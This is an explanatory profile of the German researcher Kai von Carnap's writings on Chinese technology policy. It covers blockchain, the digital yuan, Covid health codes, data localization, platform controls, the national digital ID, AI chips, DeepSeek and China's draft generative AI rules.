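# Kai von Carnap on China's technology policy and artificial intelligence

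## Who is Kai von Carnap, and which writings show the views?

Kai von Carnap is a German researcher who studies how China regulates technology companies, data and the internet, and what that means for Europe. Von Carnap published most of this work while an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. It often mentions AI, but usually as one use of data among others. Only one of the main publications is about AI, and von Carnap wrote it with three colleagues.

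### Career

Von Carnap had probably joined MERICS by spring 2019, though the exact date is unclear. The institute's profile page, *Kai von Carnap*, gives the title "Former Analyst" and no dates. The earliest piece under von Carnap's name in MERICS's *Digital China*, a dated list of publications, is a comment of 26 April 2019 on Chinese blockchains (shared digital ledgers that need no central bookkeeper).

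The job lasted until autumn 2023. A contributor note in *Fragmenting Cyberspace* (2023), by von Carnap, Hmaidi and colleagues, places von Carnap in the institute's science, technology and innovation team, working on the relation between the party-state and information technology. China researchers usually use "party-state" to mean the government and the Chinese Communist Party as one system of rule. The note, printed in November 2023, already calls von Carnap an independent researcher.

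From June 2024 to May 2026 von Carnap was an associate fellow at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a foreign-policy think tank, working on how private actors interact with state-led technology development in China, according to DGAP's *Kai von Carnap*. Associate fellows, who make up about half of DGAP's roughly 75 experts, work on contract rather than as permanent staff, which left room for a second post. Since October 2024 von Carnap has been a research associate at the University of Trier, in a project called "Digital Sovereignty of Europe", while writing a doctorate on internet governance and state power. This now seems to be the main post. The university's page still lists the DGAP fellowship as current, so other details there may also be out of date, but the research initiative behind the project runs until 2028.

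### MERICS and its funders

The private foundation Stiftung Mercator was MERICS's only funder from the institute's start in 2013 until 2018. Since 2019 MERICS has also raised money from governments and other institutions. Its yearly public accounts start with 2024, the year after von Carnap left, so the earlier funding mix is harder to determine. According to MERICS's *Transparency* page, the foundation supplied 52.6 percent of the funding in 2024, when the budget was about €3.96 million. That year the German government decided to add €500,000 annually. Project money came from the German Foreign Office and Chancellery, the European Commission and two British ministries, among others. The 56 member organisations, 24 of them private, paid a total of about €240,000, or some 6 percent of the budget.

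The German Federal Foreign Office paid for both of the long reports of November 2023, *Fragmenting Cyberspace* and *AI Entanglements* (2023), by Arcesati, Chang and colleagues. Both advise European governments, so the advice was partly addressed to the ministry itself. MERICS states in each that it keeps sole editorial control and that the views are the authors' own. *Fragmenting Cyberspace* gives some support to that, since its conclusion includes a promise to "overcome European indecision", which is unflattering to a European foreign ministry. Despite the disclaimer, funding can still influence which questions researchers take up.

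### The main writings

In order of date:

- June 2020, co-written: von Carnap, Drinhausen and Shi-Kupfer (2020), in *Tracing. Testing. Tweaking*, assess the data tools that China used against Covid-19.
- November 2020, written alone: *Technology Control Is Changing Hands*, a comment for MERICS, deals with China's new digital currency.
- March 2021, written alone: von Carnap (2021), in *Unchaining Blockchain in China*, follows blockchain from unregulated cryptocurrencies to a strategic technology.
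- 16 November 2023, co-written: *AI Entanglements* maps the ties between Europe and China in AI research and investment.
- 30 November 2023, co-written: *Fragmenting Cyberspace* covers China's part in splitting up the global internet.
- February 2024, written alone: *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, a MERICS report, concerns access to Chinese sources.
- October 2025, written alone: von Carnap (2025), in *The New Geopolitics of Online Identities*, a DGAP memo, looks at China's national digital ID and its implications for Germany.

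Von Carnap also wrote shorter pieces, including a July 2022 comment on data crossing China's borders, an April 2023 article with the MERICS analyst Antonia Hmaidi that argued for regulating TikTok instead of banning it, and a May 2023 comment on how few Chinese shoppers wanted to spend the digital yuan.

Claims are easier to trace to one person in some of the co-written reports than in others. *Fragmenting Cyberspace* has signed chapters. Von Carnap was the sole author of the chapter on web applications, co-wrote those on data flows (with Rebecca Arcesati) and internet protocols (with Hmaidi), and had no part in the one on hardware. Von Carnap's name also comes first on the cover, out of alphabetical order, which suggests a leading role. Claims in *AI Entanglements* are harder to attribute because its four authors (Arcesati, Wendy Chang, Hmaidi and von Carnap) are listed alphabetically and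 present the text as joint work. Von Carnap is also listed first on the Covid-19 report, but MERICS named Katja Drinhausen as the contact for questions.

Von Carnap was willing to endorse the conclusions of the joint reports that carry von Carnap's signature, but a co-author may have thought of them first or put them more strongly than von Carnap would have alone. The best guide to von Carnap's own thinking is therefore the solo pieces and the web applications chapter, none of which is mainly about AI.

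Readers can also easily credit von Carnap with colleagues' work by mistake. Arcesati alone wrote the two MERICS publications from those years that deal most directly with Chinese AI rules, a report on AI ethics and governance in June 2021 and a comment on generative AI in August 2023. MERICS published two comments on the digital yuan on the same day in May 2023, one by von Carnap and one by François Chimits.

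### The Covid-19 report of June 2020

*Tracing. Testing. Tweaking* came out on 24 June 2020, while European governments were arguing over their own contact-tracing apps. The Vodafone Institute, a think tank set up by the telecoms company, supported the research. The report contains an early version of a claim von Carnap makes again in later work, that the Chinese state can quickly draw on private companies' data and engineers and that the law does little to restrain it.

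The health code, a square barcode on a person's phone, was at the centre of the Chinese system. An algorithm estimated the chance that the phone's owner had the virus, using their identity, location and travel over the previous 14 days, and sometimes their own answers about symptoms and contacts. Staff at stations, supermarkets and housing complexes scanned the code. Green meant free movement, orange meant a recommended quarantine of seven days, and red meant a recommended quarantine of 14 days. In most versions, the scan retrieved the person's record from a central database.

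Hangzhou, the home city of the internet company Alibaba, went into lockdown on 3 February 2020. Alibaba assembled a team of engineers the next day and held the first public trial of its health code with the city government three days later. Within a week, the city had begun a general rollout. Shanghai, Sichuan and the rest of Zhejiang province adopted the code on 12 February, and versions from Alibaba and its partners later reached more than 200 cities. The paper also says that almost all of China's 900 million internet users had the app, but it cites a news story about a rival code from Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, so the number is better read as a measure of health codes in general.

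Von Carnap and colleagues attribute the speed to conditions that Europe did not share. Chinese cities already had dense camera networks, and most people already used "super apps" such as WeChat, which combine messaging, payment and other services and collect data on all of them. The big technology companies are privately owned, but party cells inside them, official favours and joint projects tie them to the government. The law also gave the authorities direct access to company data in a health emergency.

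Facial recognition is the clearest example of AI in the report. When the government ordered people to wear masks, existing systems recognised only about half of the masked faces. Engineers then retrained them, partly on a police identification database of some 1.2 billion people, and reported accuracy above 90 percent. The accuracy figures come from developers and an industry alliance, and the authors suspect that real performance was lower. Companies also added temperature sensors to the cameras. One supplier, Dilusense, had developed its technology partly by working for a police bureau in Xinjiang, where the authorities used it to watch Muslim Uyghurs.

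They are even more sceptical of the health codes. Hangzhou's hotline received over 50,000 complaints about unexplained results in the first week. Of the first 7.25 million verdicts, 316,000 were red and 200,000 yellow. About three months later the city had confirmed 169 cases of Covid-19, or one for roughly every 1,900 red codes. They infer from these figures that the designers meant the code to quarantine people on slight suspicion, not to identify the infected. The comparison makes that plausible but doesn't establish it, because quarantine may itself have kept the case count down. A more basic problem was that provinces did not recognise each other's codes, and officials turned travellers back at provincial borders for having the wrong app.

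The report's main point in the system's favor, that it helped revive public life, is somewhat weaker than it looks. The report shows that the codes worked as passes that let shops and offices reopen under control. But it doesn't compare places with and without codes, so it provides no evidence of how many infections the codes prevented.

On the law, the report introduces the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Beijing founded in 2014 to draft internet rules and coordinate the ministries that enforce them. The CAC answers to a commission led by Xi Jinping, the head of both party and state. In February 2020 it urged government departments to work with "capable firms" and allowed the publication of personal data without consent once sensitive details had been removed. It told citizens that the apps were voluntary, but people needed a code to enter many buildings. A working group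 under a committee that answered to the CAC oversaw apps. The group received 300 complaints about Covid-related apps in January and February, and responded by advising people to read user agreements carefully.

Local officials went beyond even these loose rules. They were under pressure to find infected people fast and had no training in data protection. Personal details leaked onto social media, and people from badly hit areas faced discrimination. The authors also collected signs of public unease, including a science magazine's online poll in which 1,198 of 1,974 people said they minded invasive data collection. Because they searched social media by hand and did no quantitative analysis, they could show that critics existed and were able to speak, but couldn't estimate how many there were.

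They thought Europe could adopt China's hospital management and diagnostic tools fairly easily, but that contact tracing built on heavy data collection and secret algorithms was incompatible with European data protection. They pointed to Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore as better models, and wanted European patients' data kept in data centres inside the EU. They expected the new data-sharing arrangements between companies and the state to outlast the pandemic, but gave only two local examples as evidence. Hangzhou had tried to introduce a health score that counted smoking and exercise, and a county in Zhejiang was testing a similar colour code for party discipline.

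One of their legal points is now out of date. In 2020 China had no general law on personal data, and they noted that two data laws were on the way. Both are now in force. They predicted that such laws would leave the government's own access to data largely unchanged.

### Generative AI, export controls and self-reliance

Much of what people now discuss as Chinese AI arrived at the end of von Carnap's time at MERICS or after he left in autumn 2023. In July 2023, seven ministries led by the CAC issued China's first general rules for public services using generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The rules took effect on 15 August, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

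Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly US limits on selling China advanced chips and the tools to make them. The introduction to MERICS's *AI entanglements* mentions them briefly and adds that American and Chinese industry remained closely connected despite them. Self-reliance is Beijing's aim of replacing foreign technology with Chinese technology in fields it considers strategic. The aim is older than the controls, but a MERICS policy brief on Chinese AI, which von Carnap did not work on, argues that US policy has made it a necessity.

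The two reports published in November 2023 draw on older research. *Fragmenting Cyberspace* was mostly completed in December 2022, and *AI Entanglements* counts research papers from 2017 to 2022. Von Carnap left MERICS more than a year before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and appears to have published nothing about the model.

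## How does the Chinese state steer technology companies?

Von Carnap examined this question most closely for blockchain, the subject of two pieces he wrote alone in 2021. A blockchain is a ledger that needs no central bookkeeper because many computers keep identical copies of it. In its original form, used by Bitcoin, anyone can take part, and people whose computers check new entries ("miners") earn digital coins.

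### Blockchain without the coins

Around 2016, banks, companies and governments began experimenting with closed blockchains, in which an operator decides who may join. These don't need coins, because the operator doesn't have to pay strangers to check the entries. Beijing could therefore suppress cryptocurrencies and still adopt blockchains.

In *Unchaining Blockchain in China*, von Carnap describes three overlapping phases. From 2013 to 2017, the state mostly left cryptocurrencies alone. The central bank barred banks from holding Bitcoin in December 2013 but let the public keep trading it. Demand was strong because incomes were rising, people had few other investments, and the $50,000 annual limit on moving money abroad did not cover Bitcoin. Between 2014 and 2016, trades in yuan made up 50 to 99 percent of daily Bitcoin transactions. Chinese miners, helped by cheap land and electricity,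 produced about half of all new bitcoins from 2014 to 2020.

The bans came in the second phase. In September 2017 regulators closed the Chinese exchanges and outlawed initial coin offerings, in which a start-up raises money by selling its own coins. In January 2018 they also banned trading on foreign exchanges and buying coins through WeChat or Alipay. Von Carnap explains in *China sets hopes on blockchain to close cyber security gaps*, the article that accompanied the primer, that money was leaving the country without state supervision and nobody knew how much of the trade was fraudulent. Many start-ups moved abroad. In the same period, China's big technology companies entered the field with closed blockchains without coins, such as Baidu's Xuperchain.

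The third phase began on 24 October 2019, when Xi Jinping called blockchain "an important breakthrough for indigenous innovation of core technologies". In Chinese policy language, this phrase identified blockchain as a means to self-reliance. Central authorities announced 11 supporting policies in January 2020 alone, and provincial governments had issued 330 by November. Provinces offered industrial parks, subsidies and preferential treatment to compete for companies.

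The turn was less sudden than the three phases make it look. Blockchain already appeared in a five-year plan in December 2016, and Xi praised it in May 2018, in the middle of the bans. The government seems to have been sorting the industry more than changing its mind, supporting the kinds of blockchain it could supervise and banning the rest.

The results were mixed. Government services' share of new blockchain projects rose from 6 percent in 2019 to 29 percent in the first half of 2020, based on official projects that a ministry think tank collected. Beijing's Haidian district used a blockchain to combine identity, marriage, tax and housing records, so residents no longer had to hand in paper copies. Hangzhou's internet court built a platform that verified two billion transactions within months.

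Company numbers are a worse guide to success. By February 2021 a commercial database listed about 100,000 Chinese blockchain companies, nearly 28,000 of them founded in 2020. Only 1,015 projects had registered with the CAC by February 2020, a year after registration became compulsory. The two figures count different things at different dates, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Von Carnap cites reports that many of the companies had stopped operating or did not use blockchain at all, and judges that regulation was effective only in Beijing and Shanghai. Xi's endorsement probably drew in many firms that wanted the blockchain label and the subsidies.

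Von Carnap criticizes the CAC's blockchain rules for undermining security. Officials wanted blockchain partly to stop data leaks, such as the 538 million accounts from the microblogging site Weibo that turned up for sale in early 2020. Spreading data over many computers makes it harder to steal or alter in one place. But the CAC's rules of January 2019 made companies responsible for everything on their blockchains and required them to record user data and store it for up to six months. Companies also had to be able to inspect entries and change them in case of violations. Alibaba patented a method for such "administrative intervention". Because the CAC could demand user data and technical details from every registered project, it became a central point of failure, the weakness that blockchain was meant to remove.

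This is a good argument about design, though neither piece has data on whether leaks became more or less common on the new systems. It does show that the state's rules favoured supervision over security when the two conflicted.

### The digital yuan

On 12 October 2020 some 50,000 residents of Shenzhen won 200 yuan each in a lottery, paid in a digital currency that the central bank was testing. In *Technology control is changing hands*, von Carnap saw the project mainly as an attempt by the state to win back power from Alibaba and Tencent, whose payment services Alipay and WeChat Pay together held 94 percent of the market.

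Shoppers would notice little difference with the digital currency, since they would still pay by scanning a code with their phones. The central bank would issue the currency, and commercial banks, telecoms companies and payment firms would distribute it. The involvement of state-owned banks and telecoms companies would leave private payment firms in a supporting role. When the payer and recipient used different platforms, only the central bank would have full information about both. It could also stop payments more easily, and without disclosing that it had done so. Von Carnap found the technical improvements marginal and wondered why the party had passed over closed blockchains barely a year after Xi had declared blockchain strategic.

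Officials gave a friendlier account of the project. Zhou Xiaochuan, a former head of the central bank, said in 2021 that it was meant to support the private payment companies, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The e-CNY*. The design did leave them a role in distributing the currency. But a central banker who needed the companies' hundreds of millions of users had good reason to sound reassuring. The way the accounts are arranged also supports von Carnap's reading.

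The shift in control has mostly not happened, at least through the digital yuan. Von Carnap had predicted it only if the currency was broadly adopted. In the DGAP memo of October 2025, he wrote that the digital yuan was still in the pilot stage and that Alipay and WeChat Pay still dominated online payments despite state marketing and subsidies. He argued that a state-built product struggles against established platforms when it offers users nothing new.

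Direct orders worked much faster. In November 2020 four financial regulators cancelled the stock-market listing of Ant Financial, China's largest payment company, which runs Alipay. Ant had expected to raise $34 billion. However, the government could not get people to switch payment apps.

### Which foreign companies Beijing keeps

By spring 2023 the pressure on private technology companies had eased. In early April the new premier, Li Qiang, and the industry and science ministers met start-ups including the satellite maker Galaxy Space, HyperStrong and Horizon Robotics. MERICS's *China Essentials*, a German-language briefing, treated the meeting as further evidence that the regulatory crackdown was over. A party commission under Xi had also promised private companies more support in developing Chinese technology, particularly in green energy, semiconductors, software and AI, and biotechnology.

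The briefing quoted von Carnap as saying that Beijing wanted to secure its access to strategic production that it could not replace, and was substituting Chinese companies for foreign ones wherever it could. He said conditions would worsen for foreign technology companies that China could do without, but Beijing would try to persuade those with useful technology or know-how to stay.

The unsigned text around the quotation gives four European companies as examples. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for chip production, and the German chemicals company BASF received preferential treatment. Nokia came under pressure to keep up a joint venture with Huawei on connected devices, and SAP faced new competition from Huawei in its core business, industrial software. ASML is the clearest case, since no Chinese company could match its best machines. The Nokia example suggests that "persuade" was a mild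 word for what some companies experienced. The SAP example is weaker evidence, because a new competitor does not by itself prove government policy. Each company gets a sentence or less, so the examples illustrate von Carnap's rule but do little to test it.

### Chips and export controls

AI chips are a better test, because China depends heavily on one foreign supplier, the American company Nvidia, and the US government limits what Nvidia may sell there. As with DeepSeek, von Carnap appears to have published no separate comment on AI chips, so the comparison with his 2023 assessment is not his own.

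He came closest in the introduction to *AI Entanglements*, which he wrote with Arcesati and other colleagues. It listed restrictions on exports to leading Chinese AI companies, limits on semiconductor technology for AI, and US plans to screen American investment in Chinese AI.

His three co-authors returned to the subject without him in July 2025. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi 2025) shows that state support differs greatly between the layers of AI technology and is heaviest for chips. A national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, invested 139 billion yuan in a first phase from 2014 and 204 billion in a second, and in 2024 the government announced a third phase of 340 billion. Some of the investments failed badly, as when the chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup collapsed. But the fund also helped build up SMIC, then the only Chinese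 company able to make chips at the advanced 7-nanometre level.

Huawei, a private company, coordinates much of this effort. US sanctions from 2019 onward cut it off from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, so it turned to SMIC and now has access to as much as 70 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity. Huawei's investment arm buys stakes in suppliers, often together with a fund owned by the city of Shenzhen.

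In mid-2025 Huawei's AI chips were still not good enough. Nvidia had sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei had sold 200,000 AI chips, even though they were cheaper. Huawei's chips crashed often, and most developers had written their models for Nvidia's software. DeepSeek judged the best Huawei chip of the time inadequate for training. Developers were also reluctant to adopt Huawei's MindSpore, a toolkit for building AI models, just as shoppers had been reluctant to adopt the digital yuan. On Gitee, a code-sharing site with government backing, a search for MindSpore returned 684 results, while searches for the American-made toolkits PyTorch and TensorFlow each returned more than 10,000.

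Chinese chipmakers have since gained a lot of market share at home. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei held 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put Chinese makers' combined share above half, but found that Nvidia still leads in chips for training the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due on sale in 2027 and that Huawei still trails Nvidia's best products.

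Market share overstates progress towards self-reliance, though, because Nvidia's loss is partly due to American policy. In April 2025, for instance, Washington began requiring licences to export the H20 to China, with refusal as the default. A Chinese buyer who takes a Huawei chip because the Nvidia one is unavailable has not necessarily found an equal substitute.

Wendy Chang wrote in March 2026, in a comment listed on MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page, that Beijing was balancing self-reliance against AI growth by accepting Nvidia's H200 chips. This fits well with von Carnap's 2023 assessment that Beijing keeps a foreign supplier for as long as no Chinese company can replace it. But the assessment omits Washington's role in deciding which AI chips can be sold to China before Beijing chooses whether to accept them.

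### Does DeepSeek fit?

DeepSeek is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the state leads Chinese innovation. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). Its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January 2025, soon after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

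The government played little direct part in DeepSeek's success. Chang and colleagues found that AI models receive far less direct state support than chips do, and describe DeepSeek as little known before its breakthrough. Its engineers combined existing techniques to save computing power and drew on openly shared research from around the world. By the company's account, they trained R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States banned from export only in October 2023. Others estimate that DeepSeek had many more Nvidia chips, and some members of the US Congress began an inquiry into possible smuggling. Either way, DeepSeek built its best-known model on American hardware, so the model is far from an example of technological self-reliance.

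There is also a reasonable case that the state helped DeepSeek. Beijing quickly banned the leading Western chatbots, giving Chinese developers a protected home market. It had promoted open-source software for years. Local governments hand out vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's computing costs, and Chang and colleagues single out Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, for its support of start-ups. None of this shows that DeepSeek needed the help. Dozens of competitors that did less well had access to the same protected market and vouchers, so these policies better explain why China has many model developers than why DeepSeek stood out. Public spending was also wasteful. Up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity stood unused, much as thousands of blockchain companies had sat idle.

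State-backed investors bought into DeepSeek after it had succeeded. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company's first outside funding round, in mid-2026, left Liang in control. The second, that autumn, raised nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company records showing that the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom took part, but the largest contributors were Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL. The round's investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, so its stake in DeepSeek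 is roughly 1.3 percent.

DeepSeek began without state leadership but is no longer independent of the state. This somewhat resembles von Carnap's account of blockchain, in which private founders built an industry before China's leadership took much interest. The state shut down much of that industry in 2017, whereas it bought shares in DeepSeek. Its influence does not depend on those shares, since some DeepSeek employees were reportedly under travel restrictions by July 2025, before either funding round.

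## How does China control data and online content, and what does that mean for AI?

China's early internet censorship consisted largely of blocks that an official could lift in minutes. The Great Firewall, which filters traffic between China and the rest of the world, blocked the New York Times's address, for example. In *Fragmenting Cyberspace*, von Carnap and colleagues argue that China has since added barriers that are much harder to remove, because they are built into laws, technical standards and the routing of data. Once companies and engineers have rebuilt their systems around such a rule, they cannot easily change them back.

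Both sorts of barrier count as internet fragmentation, the splitting of the internet into parts that connect poorly. The authors also attribute fragmentation to European privacy law and to American moves to halt undersea cable projects and ban TikTok. They thought deep technical fragmentation was still fairly modest.

### Routing and encryption

The technical part of the argument is based on *Fragmenting network protocols*, a chapter by Hmaidi and von Carnap about the shared rules machines use to exchange data on the internet. Its main example is IPv6+, a Chinese extension of IPv6, the newest global addressing standard. Hmaidi and von Carnap explain that IPv6+ lets a sender tell the network what type of content a packet holds and which route it should take. Standard IPv6 does not share this information, so networks treat all traffic alike. A government could use IPv6+ to speed up approved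 material and slow down the rest, and users would find the slowdown harder to notice than a blocked page.

In April 2023 eight Chinese agencies called for more than 50 "IPv6+ innovation cities" by 2025, according to MERICS's *Forging and foundry industries + AI + Aligning university majors with strategic goals*, an issue of the institute's briefing on Chinese industry. But censorship through IPv6+ is a predicted danger, and the chapter gives no example of anyone using it that way. Even by the chapter's account, factories could benefit from networks that give some traffic priority. China had had little success abroad in pushing for more state control over protocols.

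Encryption is a more immediate problem. When a browser opens an encrypted website, it normally sends the site's name in readable form first, so censors can see where the user is going. Newer encryption hides the name too, so China blocks every connection that uses it, in both directions. Officials could lift that block as easily as the one on the New York Times, but until they do, each foreign site that adopts the newer encryption becomes unreachable from China.

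### The data island

Von Carnap and Rebecca Arcesati compare China to an island whose government decides which ships may come and, above all, which may leave. They mean data localization, the legal duty to store certain data inside the country and to get approval before sending it abroad. It rests on three laws:

- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, makes operators of critical systems, such as telecoms and energy networks, store personal and "important" data in China.
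- The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, adds a stricter category of "national core data" and obliges companies to share data with the authorities on request.
- The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, limits what companies may do with personal data and sets out several routes for exporting it.

None of them does much to restrain the state. Public bodies can collect personal data without consent, much as von Carnap and colleagues predicted in their 2020 Covid-19 report. When more than a billion records leaked from a Shanghai police database in July 2022, the authorities censored online comment and summoned executives from Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the database.

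One of Beijing's two motives for keeping data at home is fear of foreign spying, which grew after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. As an example, the chapter describes Beijing halting the ride-hailing company Didi's debut on a US stock exchange. This is slightly wrong, because the Cyberspace Administration of China announced its investigation just after Didi had listed.

The other motive is economic. Chinese policy treats data as a "factor of production", like land or labour, and wants companies to trade it on a national market. Von Carnap and Arcesati expected the government to use this market to promote Chinese innovation in digital industries such as AI. They give no example of an AI system that improved as a result. The benefit probably depends on the kind of AI. Driverless cars and medical software need records that companies and hospitals hold, while developers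 train chatbots largely on public text.

Foreign companies could end up supplying some of this data. In January 2024, after von Carnap had left the institute, 17 agencies issued a three-year plan to use data more widely in the economy. MERICS (2024) warned that the government might require companies to contribute to local databases, which would put the confidentiality of foreign firms' key information at risk. The controls also hurt Chinese science. Genetic data is not allowed to leave the country, so researchers in China have trouble sharing it with foreign partners.

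### How a company gets data out

Suppose a Chinese company has an app for runners with 150,000 users and wants to send their names and email addresses to a partner in Germany. Under the rules that von Carnap and Arcesati describe, the company needed a security assessment because the threshold for exporting such data was 100,000 people. It first had to do its own review of the transfer and the recipient, and then apply to the CAC. The threshold for exporting the users' running routes was only 10,000 people, because the law treats a person's whereabouts as sensitive. If the app grew to more than a million users and the company wanted to list its shares in New York, it would need a separate cybersecurity review.

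The CAC proposed easier rules for data exports in October 2023, and the chapter left open whether regulators would adopt them. They did, and since March 2024 most companies have needed an assessment for ordinary personal data only if they export data on more than a million people in a year. Between 100,000 and a million, they can use a standard contract or a certificate instead, and below 100,000 they usually need neither. Companies may now also assume that their data isn't "important" unless the authorities have said it is. Certification rules that took effect in January 2026 kept the same thresholds.

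So the running company could now send its 150,000 names under a standard contract, but it would still need an assessment to send the routes of more than 10,000 users.

So ordinary business data can now leave China more easily, and the chapter's gloomier scenario has not come about. But some of the separation will outlast the stricter rules, because a company that has split its data systems has little reason to merge them when the rules could tighten again. Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' data to state-owned servers, and BMW and Tesla had opened data storage sites in China.

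### Platforms and registration

Von Carnap's chapter on web applications describes regulators removing barriers between platforms within China while doing the opposite towards the outside world. China's big platforms grew up as "walled gardens" that kept users and content inside. Many blocked links to competitors, so people shared things between apps by taking screenshots, and search engines such as Baidu could not find most of the content. Regulators have since removed some of these barriers by making platforms allow links to rivals, outlawing contracts that tied sellers to one platform, and banning algorithms that hide other companies' information.

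Von Carnap calls the result a "fortified courtyard", with fewer walls between platforms and a higher one around them all. Platforms may open only links on an approved list, which gives censors more control than a list of banned links would.

The outer layer of China's online controls consists largely of registration rules. China has had a real-name requirement since 2012, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 barred internet companies from serving users who would not identify themselves. In 2021 the CAC made a phone number the minimum for registering with 39 types of app. Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity documents, so users are easy to trace across platforms.

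The same rule can exclude foreigners. Von Carnap tested 18 popular platforms and found that 13 accepted phone numbers only from certain countries. Six accepted only Chinese numbers, among them the video app Douyin and the academic database CNKI. None let users register with only an email address. Von Carnap acknowledges that no one had systematically studied such discrimination and that platforms seemed to decide case by case. The chapter's explanation, that the aim is probably to prevent espionage and foreign access, is therefore an inference from the pattern.

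The courtyard image may also overstate the state's control. *Governing Digital China, with Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo* (Kuo, 2026) introduces a book that describes a government dependent on a digital ecosystem it doesn't fully own and can never fully control. Von Carnap's own case study also suggests limits to that control. While regulators were opening up the platforms, WeChat was putting up a new wall by building small programs, written in its own coding language, that run only inside WeChat.

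### What outsiders can still read

Von Carnap returned to the subject with better data in *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, published by MERICS in February 2024. Vincent Brussee, who specialises in analysing Chinese texts by computer, co-wrote the paper, although the institute's list of publications names only von Carnap.

Brussee and von Carnap tested access to Chinese websites from nine virtual servers around the world and two systems in Germany. On average, 74 percent of links to 517 government sites worked, compared with 90.7 percent for the 1,000 most popular sites. Deliberate blocking of foreign users affected only 3 percent of the government sites, more of them in Anhui than in any other province. Faulty websites and servers accounted for another 10 percent, and bottlenecks and other technical problems for 13 percent. The bottlenecks are partly political,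 since China sends all its international traffic through a few points that it can monitor. Still, the figures suggest that the limits on foreign access are less planned than the word "fortified" implies.

Apps were harder to get. Of the 58 Chinese apps with more than 100 million monthly users, only 17 were available in Germany from both Apple's and Google's stores. But China bans Google's store, so many developers had never made a version for it.

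Brussee and von Carnap found a clearer trend in how much the government publishes. Chinese policy documents carry serial numbers, so a gap in the numbering reveals an unpublished document. By this measure, the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88 percent of its documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. Publication of documents on science and innovation began to fall after 2017, and the science ministry kept its five-year plan for the field secret. They judge that restrictions are growing fastest in technology policy. People who study China's AI plans from abroad therefore have less evidence, and a larger share of it is public because that suits the government.

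They see this as an adjustment of the old system, since Beijing still needs to publish rules that citizens and companies must follow. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) is more pessimistic and sees signs of a lasting tightening, whereas earlier crackdowns were temporary. It also cautions that people are comparing the present with an unusually open period. The same caution applies to the State Council figures, which start from their highest point.

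### The national digital ID

In July 2025 China introduced a digital ID that moves identity checks from private platforms to the state. A central system issues users an online number and an encrypted certificate. Under an approach officially called "usable but not visible", the system confirms to a platform that a person logging in is genuine without passing on their name or ID number.

In the October 2025 DGAP memo, von Carnap credits the design with reducing the personal data that platforms could leak and giving users more say over what private companies know about them. But the state can always trace a login back to a person. The police ministry says the system cannot track users, while campaign groups warn that it could let the authorities follow a person across platforms.

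Von Carnap also points out that the ID conflicts with plans for a national data market, which Xi Jinping began to promote in 2019. Beijing wants companies to collect, share and sell data, but a platform that learns only that a user has passed the check has less to sell. He doesn't discuss AI here, but the conflict would also affect AI developers who hoped to buy such data. The effect was still small, because only about 6 million people, less than 0.5 percent of the population, actively used the ID, but some officials wanted to make it compulsory.

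Von Carnap advises European governments to check which platforms may request data from digital identity wallets and to quickly remove any that misuse the data. In von Carnap's view, the EU should also set the terms on which it would recognise IDs from other countries, since China is already testing mutual recognition with Singapore and Hong Kong.

### The draft rules for chatbots

Chatbots made older methods of censorship less useful, because a censor can search a web page or an email for forbidden words, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert comments, the China analyst Paul Triolo argued that the CAC would therefore have to make companies build political limits into their models. Developers can do this by filtering the text a model learns from, and by having people rate its answers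 and using those ratings to train it away from unwanted ones.

The CAC published draft rules on 11 April 2023, and MERICS discussed them in the same industry briefing that covered IPv6+. The item has no named author, so the analysis is best credited to MERICS. Von Carnap may have contributed, since the September 2023 issue is credited jointly to Alexander Brown, Gregor Sebastian and von Carnap.

The institute's main point was that the draft made providers, the companies that offer the service, legally responsible. It concluded that foreign companies in China could use Chinese chatbots without worrying about liability for the output. That holds for a company whose staff use a chatbot at work. But the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), defined "providers" to include anyone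 using generative AI to offer such services. A foreign retailer that built a public chatbot on a Chinese model would therefore probably have been liable itself.

MERICS also expected the rules to speed up China's digital decoupling from the rest of the world, because multinationals would need one AI system for China and another for everywhere else. The prediction was reasonable, but the rules were only one cause of the decoupling. OpenAI's services were already unavailable in China, as the item mentions. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a later MERICS brief by Arcesati, describes a wider separation of the Chinese and American AI industries.

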